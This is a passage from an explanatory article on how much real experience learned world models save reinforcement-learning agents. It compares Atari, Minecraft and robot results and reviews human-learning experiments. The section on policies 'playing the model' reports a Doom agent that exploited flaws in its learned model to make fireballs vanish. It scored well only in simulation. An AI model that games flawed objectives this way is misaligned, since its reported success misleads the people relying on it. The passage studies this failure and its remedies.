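2. From the same recordings, it learns to predict which action the agent took, given the current state and the state where the episode ended.
3. It sets the rewarding state as its goal and takes the actions it would predict for an episode that ended there.

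Such a method is called goal-conditioned. It learns even from failures, because an attempt with three wrong actions still shows how each action affects the final state. It learns what success looks like from the first branch and how to produce it from the second. Pinon and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs grows as a fixed power of H, while a large class of other methods needs exponentially many calls to the environment or a simulator of it.

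That class includes planners that search a tree of possible moves and use the model only to look up the next state. With a simulator, the learner may be able to run the exponentially many trials in computation instead of in reality, but a long lock requires too many either way. The proof assumes that the learner treats all the numbers describing a state alike, without knowing in advance which ones matter. Methods that use the model's internal workings can escape the limit. These include Dreamer, which calculates how a small change in an action would change later rewards, and planners that work with symbolic rules. An agent that can reason "the third light is red, so the third switch is wrong" doesn't need to try the other settings, in reality or in simulation.

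In the accompanying experiment, the goal-conditioned method trained on 1,000 episodes and two model-free methods trained on 50,000 each. As the sequences grew longer, the model-free methods soon failed, while the goal-conditioned method kept succeeding on much longer ones. Pinon and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, designed their problems to expose this difference, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. The goal-conditioned method has the advantage that nobody had to give it a list of candidate locks.

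### Stored experience as a model

In a world without chance, even a perfect model adds nothing to the recording of a step the agent has already taken, as Dyna-Q's table illustrates. The case against learned models starts from this point. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that if the agent uses an imperfect model only to generate extra practice from states it has already visited, replaying real steps should work at least as well.

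Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this against SimPLe, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play by training its policy only inside a learned model. SimPLe had done well in an earlier comparison with the model-free Rainbow, but Rainbow's settings were meant for 200 million frames. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed a few of those settings so that Rainbow updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, began replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and credited actions with rewards over the next 20 steps instead of three.

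| | SimPLe | Adjusted Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps per game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Simulated or replayed steps | 15.2 million | 3.2 million |

On 26 games, the adjusted Rainbow reached SimPLe's median score after 70,000 real steps and was about 25% above it after 100,000. It did better in 17 of the games. A model-free program thus got much of what had looked like the benefit of a model simply by making more use of its recordings. The comparison includes only one model-based system, from 2019, so it doesn't show whether better models would win. To support later claims that a model saves real trials, the model should beat both a learner that uses each step once and one that replays its recordings with a similar amount of computation.

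Young and colleagues accept the argument for tables but not in general, and their small maze shows why. Even a one-step rollout from a recorded state can try an action the agent never took there, which replay can't do.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to help in other roles, especially in choosing the next action. If a model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, an agent that plans with it will go there, hit a wall, and get the data it needs to correct the model. An agent that instead trains on imagined trips through the shortcut may learn wrong value estimates. In a four-room maze, agents that used a learned model to search further ahead before each move needed fewer real steps.

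Practising on imagined steps can also make learning unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe two states whose estimated values, w and 2w, depend on the same adjustable number. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is zero. In the extreme case, the agent keeps updating the first state, from which its model predicts a move to the second, and never updates the second. With γ = 0.99, every update pulls w towards 1.98w. Starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate passes 11,000 after 100 updates. This can happen even if the model's prediction is correct. Replaying whole episodes prevents it here, because the agent then also updates the states it moved to. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that such failures are not inevitable, and SimPLe was stable enough to learn.

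### How a one percent error can cost half the value

The simulation lemma bounds how far a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a sharper version. The lemma assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It also assumes that in any state, the model's expected reward is off by at most ε and its transition probabilities are off by at most δ in L1 norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each possible next state.

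For any policy, the original lemma limits the difference between its real value and its value in the model to

ε/(1 − γ) + γδ / (2(1 − γ)²)

and the sharper version limits it to

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ/2)).

If a model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, one state's probability is 0.01 too low and another's is 0.01 too high, so δ is 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, so the original lemma's error bound of 99 guarantees almost nothing. The sharper version's bound is about 49.75.

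Lobel and Parr use a two-state world to show that this limit can't be lowered. The agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its discounted value is 100. The model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. Under the model, the agent has only an even chance of still receiving rewards after 69 steps, and the predicted value is 50.25. The original lemma is too pessimistic because it adds a full 1% of misplaced probability at every step, as though the same probability could be misplaced more than once.

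The effect of a model error depends heavily on how far ahead the agent has to look. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and the same 1% error can distort it by at most 0.83, or about 8%.

According to Lobel and Parr, an agent that acts on a wrong model can lose up to twice the model's error in value, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent chooses. For γ = 0.99, this loss can reach 99.5 out of 100. These are worst cases. Many wrong predictions lead to states worth about the same as the right ones, and an agent that replans after every real step doesn't have to rely on a prediction it made 69 steps ago.

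### When the policy plays the model

Planning tends to make a model's errors worse because it favors plans that the model overrates. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans of similar quality, and its model overrates ten of them by 50 points and predicts the rest correctly. The average error is half a point, but the agent will choose one of the ten because they have the highest predicted scores, and that plan will score 50 points less than predicted.

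Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen in their Doom experiment. In early runs, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage because it received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode.

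A setting called the temperature controlled the noise that they added as a remedy. The scores are the average number of steps the agent survived, out of a possible 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random in the real game averaged 210. The agent trained at the lowest temperature scored nearly perfectly inside the model but did worse than the random agent in the real game. This case is extreme, because the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent could no longer reliably exploit the model's flaws. Individual scores at this setting varied widely, by more than 500 points either way. Finding the best temperature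 also required play in the real game, because scores inside the model were highest at the temperature that gave the worst real scores.

Another remedy is to start rollouts from states the agent has actually visited and keep them short, so that fewer errors build up. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, a ten-step rollout is error-free about 90% of the time and a 100-step rollout about 37%. A value estimate can account for rewards after the rollout ends, as in Dreamer. But short rollouts discover less. In Young and colleagues' maze, the agent with data from only the farthest cell needed ten-step rollouts to find the path, and one-step rollouts never left the neighbourhood of that cell.

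An agent can also train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same experience but start from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, so the agent can stop a rollout when the predictions spread too far apart, or judge each plan by its least favourable forecast. A plan that exploits an error in one model will often fail in the others. This protection is incomplete because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly thought that models that estimate their own uncertainty helped to some extent but did not fully solve the problem.

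Disagreement is useful for exploration too. In the example of the 64 rules, the best trial was the one on which the candidates split evenly. An agent should avoid places where its models disagree if it wants reward now, but go there if it wants a better model.

A learner must eventually test its policy in the real environment, and the general algorithm of Sun and colleagues makes this test part of learning. From the models not yet ruled out, it picks the one that predicts the most reward and follows that model's best policy in reality. If the real reward matches the prediction, the algorithm stops. If not, it finds a step at which the prediction was wrong, collects more trials there, and discards every model they contradict. A model with an imaginary shortcut tends to predict a high reward, so the algorithm is likely to test it early, which uses some real trials.

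## How much real experience have agents with learned world models saved?

One early success was PILCO, a program by Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen. In 2011, it learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart from seconds of real interaction. The physics is very simple. Four numbers describe the cart and pole: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. These change smoothly, so what happens at one angle is a good guide to what will happen at a slightly different one, and the program can learn a lot from a few seconds of data.

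Model-based agents had far more trouble with images, as Irpan had noticed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that some agents played very well but needed enormous amounts of play, while others needed little play but scored poorly.

### Two hours per game

Much of the evidence since then comes from the Atari 100k benchmark, introduced in 2019 with the program SimPLe. An agent is allowed 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 111 minutes of play, about as long as the professional tester practised before setting the human scores. The agent learns each game separately, usually starting from random weights. The games are also relatively easy. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) says they don't require advanced exploration or memory.

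To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers convert each result to

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so that random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%.

SimPLe, whose model predicted the next frames of the game, had a mean score of 44% and a median of 14%, and it beat the tester in two of the 26 games. The adjusted Rainbow, which had no model, did as well simply by replaying its recordings more often. Ye and colleagues gave MuZero the same two hours of play, which was too little information to train its model. It did little better than SimPLe, with a mean of 56% and a median of 23%.

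Ye and colleagues then made three changes to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero:

1. **A richer target for the model.** MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and preferred moves. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state its model predicted with the one it computes from the next real screen, so every step supplies at least a few hundred numbers to learn from.
2. **Total reward instead of reward per step.** In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to say on which frame the opponent will score. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of rewards over a stretch of play.
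3. **A correction for old recordings.** An early recording shows what a weaker policy earned. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards the older the recording is, then searches in the model from the point where it stops to estimate what its current policy would earn from there.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the richer target | 88% | 34% |
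| Without total rewards | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction | 147% | 84% |

The richer target matters most. Only with it could Ye and colleagues roughly reconstruct future screens from the model's predicted states, which supports Young and colleagues' doubts about MuZero's kind of model. Removing the correction is the closest test of the benefit of simulated experience, and it lowers the mean by 47 points and the median by 25. Every version used some search, so the table doesn't show how much planning contributed overall.

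The mean also overstates how well EfficientZero did. In Breakout it scored 414 points against the tester's 31, or over 1,400%, and without that game the mean would be about 145%. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 games, but in Private Eye it scored 97 points while the tester scored almost 70,000. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) adds that EfficientZero restarted levels early to get more varied data, which makes it hard to compare with agents that played by the usual rules.

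### The same scores without simulated play

For two years, EfficientZero was the best evidence that a learned model was the way to reach human-level scores on this budget. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) then presented BBF, an agent that reached a similar level without running any rollouts.

BBF resembles DQN but has a much larger network and updates it eight times after every action, whereas DQN made one update for every four actions. Reusing a few recordings this heavily normally makes a network fit its early experience so closely that it has trouble learning from what comes later. To counter this, every 40,000 updates BBF resets the final layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values, then relearns from the stored recordings. After each reset, it credits an action with the rewards of the next ten steps, which speeds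 up learning, and gradually shortens this window to three steps, which makes learning more accurate.

Ye and colleagues report that DQN, after 200 million frames per game, had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same 26 games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists a mean of 225% and a median of 92% for BBF. BBF thus closely matched DQN's averages with a five-hundredth of the play. Because Schwarzer and colleagues had developed BBF on these games, they also ran it on 29 others. Those proved harder, but BBF again roughly matched a DQN that had 500 times as much data.

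An agent can therefore cut its real play in these games by a factor of 500 without simulating any trials. So the comparison people often made between EfficientZero and DQN is a poor measure of how much real play EfficientZero's world model saved.

BBF is labelled model-free, but besides learning values, its network learns to predict a compressed description of future screens from the actions taken. Schwarzer and colleagues call this objective extremely similar to EfficientZero's richer target, and removing it lowered BBF's score substantially. BBF uses the predictions only to train the network to extract useful features, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing experiment, and never to choose or evaluate an action.

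The two programs also reuse their data about equally. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per action, but each update draws on eight times as many recorded steps as one of BBF's. Both programs replay their data heavily and train a network to predict, but only EfficientZero plans. Most of the saving over DQN therefore probably comes from replay and prediction, although this is not a controlled experiment because the programs differ in many other ways. For each game, EfficientZero needed four graphics processors and 512 processor cores for 8.5 hours, while BBF needed half a graphics processor and a single CPU for ten hours.

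### The leaders in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2, which searches its learned model before every action, as the record holder on Atari 100k. Agents that use a model only to train their policy in imagination have improved a good deal since SimPLe, but they still score lower than it does. The strongest of these agents in the comparison published with *DyMoDreamer* (2025) is DyMoDreamer.

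| Agent | Use of its predictions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | trains the policy in rollouts | 44% | 14% |
| DreamerV3 | trains the policy in rollouts | 125% | 49% |
| DyMoDreamer | trains the policy in rollouts | 157% | 71% |
| EfficientZero | searches before each action | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | trains the network only | 225% | 92% |

Freeway shows one reason for the gap. The player scores only by getting all the way across a busy road, which random play will almost certainly never do within the budget. DreamerV3 scored zero and DyMoDreamer 6.4, against 30 for a person. An agent that has never received a reward can't learn to predict one, so its imagined games contain no reward to learn from. This problem can be overcome, since DIAMOND, another agent that trains in imagination, scored 33.

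On the model-free side, Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five copies of BBF side by side and averaged their value estimates, which cancels out part of the error. They measured the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all results, so that a game like Breakout couldn't dominate the score. Averaging the five copies raised it from 84% to 96% and used about eight times the computation. Widening a single BBF network to roughly the same total size lowered it to 72% and used 14 times the computation. All three agents made only two updates per action to save computing time. The original BBF makes eight and reaches about 105%. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their version to gain from more updates too, but have not tested this.

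Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two tasks outside Atari. The larger versions scored higher and needed less interaction. Most of DreamerV3's performance depends on learning to reconstruct what it observes rather than learning to predict rewards and values.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Two hours are enough for Breakout, but in Minecraft rewards come much later. Each game begins in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player has to collect or make a series of items, including wood, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe, each of which helps to get the next. Getting a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

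DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft entirely from its own play, with rewards only for reaching each of 12 milestones along the way. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps. The model-free programs that Hafner and colleagues ran for comparison got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues say 100 million steps is about 100 days of game time, but the rate they give, 36,000 steps per half hour, works out to 58 days.

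The learned model saved a large but unknown amount of play, because nobody knows when, or whether, the other programs would have succeeded. Two months of continuous play is still a lot by human standards. But the 20 minutes an experienced player needs to find a diamond is not a fair comparison, because it leaves out the time spent learning how. Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier. They let the agent craft an item with one command, and they made blocks break faster than usual because an agent that acts partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row.

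Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the agent's own play altogether. Their Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings in which paid players used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Training had three phases:

1. A world model learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete one of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool.
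3. The agent practised these tasks in rollouts that began at moments from the recordings. A penalty kept it from straying far from the players' behaviour, which also limits its chances to exploit errors in the model.

Dreamer 4 only then entered the real game, where it received task instructions in a fixed order. It found diamonds in seven of 1,000 one-hour episodes (0.7%), made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and made a stone pickaxe in over 90%.

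| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | its own play | recordings of people |
| Amount | 100 million steps | 2,541 hours, or about 183 million frames |
| Controls | simplified | mouse and keyboard |
| Diamonds | in all ten training runs | in 0.7% of episodes |

Dreamer 4 needed no real trials of its own, but it learned from more recorded experience than DreamerV3 generated. The people in the recordings already knew how to play, so the agent didn't have to discover that wood can be made into a pickaxe. Much of the saving therefore came from prior knowledge, one of the three sources, in the form of other people's trials.

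The team's comparisons show fairly well how much the other factors contributed. An agent that started from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, and then imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. An agent that started from the world model and only imitated did better, so learning to predict the game helped more than Gemma 3's general knowledge. Practice in imagination raised the success rates further, especially for the hardest items, and made the agent faster. An older agent, OpenAI's VPT, had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, about a hundred times as much material. It made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got further.

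A person tested the world model by attempting 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and succeeded in 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the world model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. An agent can practise chopping wood in such a simulation, but would struggle to practise anything that depends on what happened a minute ago.

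### Robots that practise in a learned model

The savings with robots look more modest so far. In 2022, the DayDreamer project used the Dreamer method to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour of real time, without a programmed simulator. The 2026 projects mostly involve robot arms. They often start with a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations, then improve it using a learned model that generates video of what the arm would do.

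*WorldSample* (2026) has the most useful comparison because it reports the number of real steps. Its robot keeps practising in the real world, and the world model adds generated experience to each real attempt. The comparison method, HIL-SERL, used the same number of demonstrations and the same rules for when a person could step in, but no world model. Over five tasks, the average success rate was 82% with the model and 56% without it. The robot with the world model reached 95% success with 50% fewer real steps on an insertion task and 33% fewer on a sorting task. The larger saving is a factor of two, compared with a factor of 500 in Atari, but HIL-SERL was already much more efficient than DQN.

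Other studies compare a policy before and after training with a world model. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the average success rate over four real-robot tasks rose from 43% to 75%. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model predicts touch as well as images, simulated practice raised one policy from 59% to 71% and a weaker one from 11% to 19%. These results show that simulated practice carries over to real objects, but not how many real attempts would have produced the same improvement.

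The weaker policy in *Physical Canvas* improved on two tasks and stayed at zero on the other two, which involved a test tube and a Rubik's Cube. A plausible explanation, as with Freeway, is that the training method favours the more successful of several imagined attempts, so it can't improve the policy when all of them fail.

The quality of the world model also affects how much a policy improves. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained the same initial policies with two world models, WorldSync and Ctrl-World, using the same amount of real interaction and simulated practice for both. The real data included 200 demonstrations each for stacking cups and packing boxes, 300 for placing bread and 500 for collecting pens. With WorldSync, the policy improved on all four tasks, and its final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than with Ctrl-World. Practice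 in Ctrl-World either did not improve the policy or made it worse at packing boxes and collecting pens. Each success rate is based on 25 trials, so a 12-point lead means three more successes, and the difference on any single task is uncertain. But WorldSync led on all four tasks, which is consistent with the simulation lemma.

Practising in a learned model can even work better than practising in a simulator that people have programmed. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies trained in a learned world model did significantly better on three of four real-robot tasks than policies trained in a conventional software simulator.

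### A new model for each environment

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, so its users avoid the many hidden trials that go into tuning. But its networks still started each task from scratch. The robot systems started with more prior knowledge but needed hundreds of demonstrations of the task they were learning.

A single network can hold models of several environments. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained one shared model on the 26 Atari 100k games and scored 110%, against 114% for STORM, an agent that learns a separate model for each game. The shared model took up half as much storage as the separate models, but it still used the full 100,000 actions in each game. A test of the proposal would give such a model a 27th game and count how many actions it needs before its predictions are good enough for an agent to practise on.

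The Dreamer 4 team ran an experiment that comes somewhat closer. Minecraft has three regions, the Overworld, the Nether and the End, each with different landscapes, blocks and items. The team trained a world model on video from all three but gave it the players' key presses only for the Overworld. They then measured how well it predicted the results of actions in the other two regions. On their scale, a model trained without any key presses scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%. The model scored 76% on one measure of image quality and 80% on another, so it had applied much of what it learned about the controls in the Overworld to the other regions.

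It did have hours of video from those places. When the team trained a model on the Overworld alone and showed it an image of the Nether, it predicted poorly. An agent that arrives somewhere unfamiliar has no such video.

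## How do people learn an unfamiliar game in minutes?

People often learn a new game in minutes without first watching any such video, so they are the main evidence that an agent can learn from few trials. But adults bring prior knowledge to any game. To find out where their speed comes from, psychologists have changed what players know or see and written programs that learn at a human pace.

### Fifteen minutes of Frostbite

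In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. The players had never tried their game before. The instructions named only the arrow keys and the space bar, so players had to work out the rest. The team compared them with Double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of DQN that ends up better than people at Amidar and Stargunner but worse at Frostbite and Venture.

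People beat random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they passed the scores that DDQN had reached after 115 hours, and in three of the four games they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes. The learning curves somewhat overstate people's performance because they show each player's best score so far, so one lucky game raises a curve permanently, whereas the tester's score is an average over about 20 games. But this kind of luck is unlikely to explain how people passed DDQN with over 100 hours less practice.

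DQN did especially badly at Frostbite, in which the player must build an igloo within a time limit amid ice floes, fish and birds. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), it stayed under 10% of human level after 924 hours. A later program reached about 46% after 231 hours, but after two hours it was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

Tsividis and colleagues then varied what people knew before their first game of Frostbite. Each group had between 63 and 72 players:

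| Condition | Average score in the first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred animals | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched somebody else play | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Without help, players needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points, so an 86-second video replaced several minutes of play. Viewers could have copied what they saw, but the manual mostly describes the objects, their roles and the goal. Tsividis and colleagues take the manual's effect as a hint that readers built a model of the game and used it to play. It is only a hint, because learning the goal and what the objects do also teaches a player a good deal about how to act. Both groups had information from other people's trials before their own first trial.

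Blurring hid whether each animal was a bird, fish, crab or clam, but made no significant difference. Tsividis and colleagues point out that recognising a bird is little help, since it could be food or an attacker. In the game, birds push the player around, which few people would expect. However, the confidence intervals are wide, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The players could also still recognise the water, the ice floes and the igloo.

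### The same game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, designed a game whose cues they could remove one at a time. The player must fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders between platforms and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The goal and the shortest route stayed the same in every version. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

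| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
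| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

Players who recognise a key can plan to fetch it before going to the door. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key first, but when the objects were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. Players did even worse when they could no longer tell where the objects were, or when things that worked the same way no longer looked the same. People normally assume that distinct things are worth investigating and that similar things behave similarly, and these assumptions are so general that they hardly feel like knowledge. Infants have a primitive notion of objects at two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months,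 well before they can quickly recognise individual objects. Dubey and colleagues observe that the assumptions people develop earliest are also the ones their players needed most.

To check whether the altered screens were just harder to make out, the team ran a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game. The agent used a form of curiosity to explore, because ordinary methods did not come close to solving even the small game. It took about as long with plain blocks, decoys or filled space as with the original pictures. Removing visual similarity was the only change that slowed it, nearly doubling the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that things that look alike are alike.

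The experiments also give a rough idea of how much of the gap the cues explain. In a very simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. When the team redrew that game with unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500 actions and the agent still needed about 4 million. In the larger game, people took an average of 20 minutes without any visual cues, 11 times as long as with them. If they played at the same rate as in the simple game, they took about 60,000 actions, still less than a sixtieth of what the agent needed for the simple game. The average may understate the difficulty, since many people gave up before they finished, and many said they could solve the game only by memorising it.

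These players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they found the game extremely hard, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also lower a player's reward. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

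### A few imagined attempts before each real one

Good assumptions reduce the number of actions worth considering, but a player still has to choose among those that remain. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) studied this choice with a physical puzzle called the Virtual Tools game. The player tries to get a red object into a green area by placing one of three oddly shaped tools anywhere allowed in the scene. After that, the objects move under gravity and the player can't intervene. If the attempt fails, the scene resets.

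The 94 participants solved 81% of the levels and took 4.5 attempts on average. The easiest level took 1.5 attempts and the hardest 9.4. Allen and colleagues explain this speed with a model they call "Sample, Simulate, Update":

1. **Sample.** The model picks an object that can move and considers placing a tool somewhere above or below it. It ignores most of the scene, where a tool would have no effect.
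2. **Simulate.** It runs the idea four times in a physics engine, the kind of program that makes things fall and bounce in a video game. Random errors in the collisions imitate the imprecision of human predictions.
3. **Act.** It carries out the idea if the predicted result is good enough. After about five ideas without a good one, it tries the best so far.
4. **Update.** It shifts its later proposals towards tools and positions that worked well, in simulation or in reality.

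The score for an idea is

1 − (average closest distance to the goal with the tool) / (closest distance without it).

Suppose the red ball would miss the goal by 50 centimetres if the player did nothing. In four simulations with a tool, the ball comes within 20, 10, 10 and 0 centimetres, an average of 10. The idea scores 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. A tool that changes nothing scores zero, even if the ball would have come close without it.

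The model needed 4.2 attempts per level, and the levels that were hard for it tended to be hard for people too. It runs only about 20 simulations before each real attempt, far fewer than MuZero's 800 per move in board games. Removing any one of sampling, simulation or updating made it perform significantly worse. On ten new levels with 50 new players, it again matched people well, although removing the updates made no reliable difference there.

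At least in this game, people's speed doesn't seem to come from learning a model on the spot. Allen and colleagues gave their program its physics engine in advance. A version that also learned the objects' weight, friction and bounciness from what it saw did no better than an otherwise equal version that didn't. The puzzles behave roughly like the everyday world, so an adult has little left to learn about them. Allen and colleagues expect people to revise their physical beliefs when they have reason to, such as when an object turns out to be glued down.

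A version of DQN trained on 4,500 random levels solved the test levels hardly more often than guessing would. This is only one model-free learner, and a better one might learn more from the same training.

Even if a program that uses simulation performs like a person, that doesn't prove that people simulate. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes the question as unsettled. People's predictions about falling towers fit noisy simulation, but recent experiments have also found people relying on a direct and rather inflexible link between what they see and what they do. This link is good enough for the task and requires no model.

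### Learning the rules of a game as a program

In most video games, the player doesn't know the rules at the start. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), which has to infer the rules. Its world model is a short program in a language for describing simple games. The program lists how each class of object moves, what happens when objects of two classes touch, and what wins or loses the game.

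EMPA compares possible programs using Bayes' rule:

P(rules | observations) ∝ P(observations | rules) × P(rules)

Once the agent has observed the game, the probability of a set of rules is proportional to how probable it was beforehand times how well it predicts those observations. EMPA treats all sets of rules as equally probable at the start, so their relative probabilities depend only on how well they predict what the agent has seen.

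For a game with ten classes of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions. If each yes-or-no result ruled out half of them, about 125 results would leave only one. EMPA also narrows the possibilities quickly, by learning the rules in separate pieces. Ten classes form only 45 pairs of different classes, and one collision shows much of how a pair interacts. If the agent's figure touches a blue block and the block disappears, EMPA predicts that every blue block will do the same.

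EMPA therefore explores by planning to cause collisions it hasn't yet seen. It searches its model for a series of actions that leads to such a collision or to a win, then carries them out unless something important differs from what it predicted. To guide the search, it breaks goals into smaller ones, such as collecting one more diamond, and favours moves that bring the relevant objects closer together.

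Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games of four to six levels each. Every object was a block of a single colour, and the colours differed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its looks. The table shows how many actions it took to complete levels in four of the games:

| Game | People and EMPA | DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | all levels in under 1,000 (typical player) | two levels in 250,000 |
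| Zelda | all levels within 500 | four levels in 100,000 |
| Zelda with three keys | all levels within 2,000 | reached the third level after 800,000 |
| Butterflies | all levels within 1,000 (best players) | four levels in 20,000 |

DDQN completed none of these games within a million actions. On a measure of efficiency that combines how many levels a player wins and how quickly, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times in 22.

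Some of this difference comes from the settings. DDQN began by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random actions to a tenth over 100,000 steps. Rainbow, which did no better on average, started learning later than it had in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments. People usually finished a whole game within 1,000 actions, so neither program could have kept up with these settings. But the settings don't explain why DDQN was still stuck after a million actions. The comparison also leaves out agents that learn a neural world model, such as Dreamer.

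EMPA learns from few trials partly because its designers built in a great deal:

- It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see.
- It knows which object it controls and which objects are walls.
- It chooses from 14 kinds of interaction, including destroying, collecting, transforming and teleporting.
- It assumes that objects affect each other only by touching, that objects of one class behave alike, and that some of them may chase or avoid others.
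- It assumes that a game ends when the number of objects of some class falls to zero, which covers almost every game in the set.

The games are written in the same language EMPA uses for its models, so the right rules were nearly always among its candidates. Sun and colleagues gave their model-based algorithm the same kind of help with the locks. EMPA also had up to 24 hours of computing time per game, so its match with people applies to real actions and doesn't explain how people find their plans so quickly.

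Besides a model built from these concepts, EMPA needed purposeful exploration and effective planning. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, it failed in many games where something useful happens only after a long series of correct moves. When they removed the aids to its search, it couldn't win a single level of some games. The results show that a suitable set of concepts, combined with purposeful exploration and planning, can produce human-like learning speed, but they leave open whether a machine could acquire those concepts by itself, or whether EMPA would cope with a game whose rules its language can't express.

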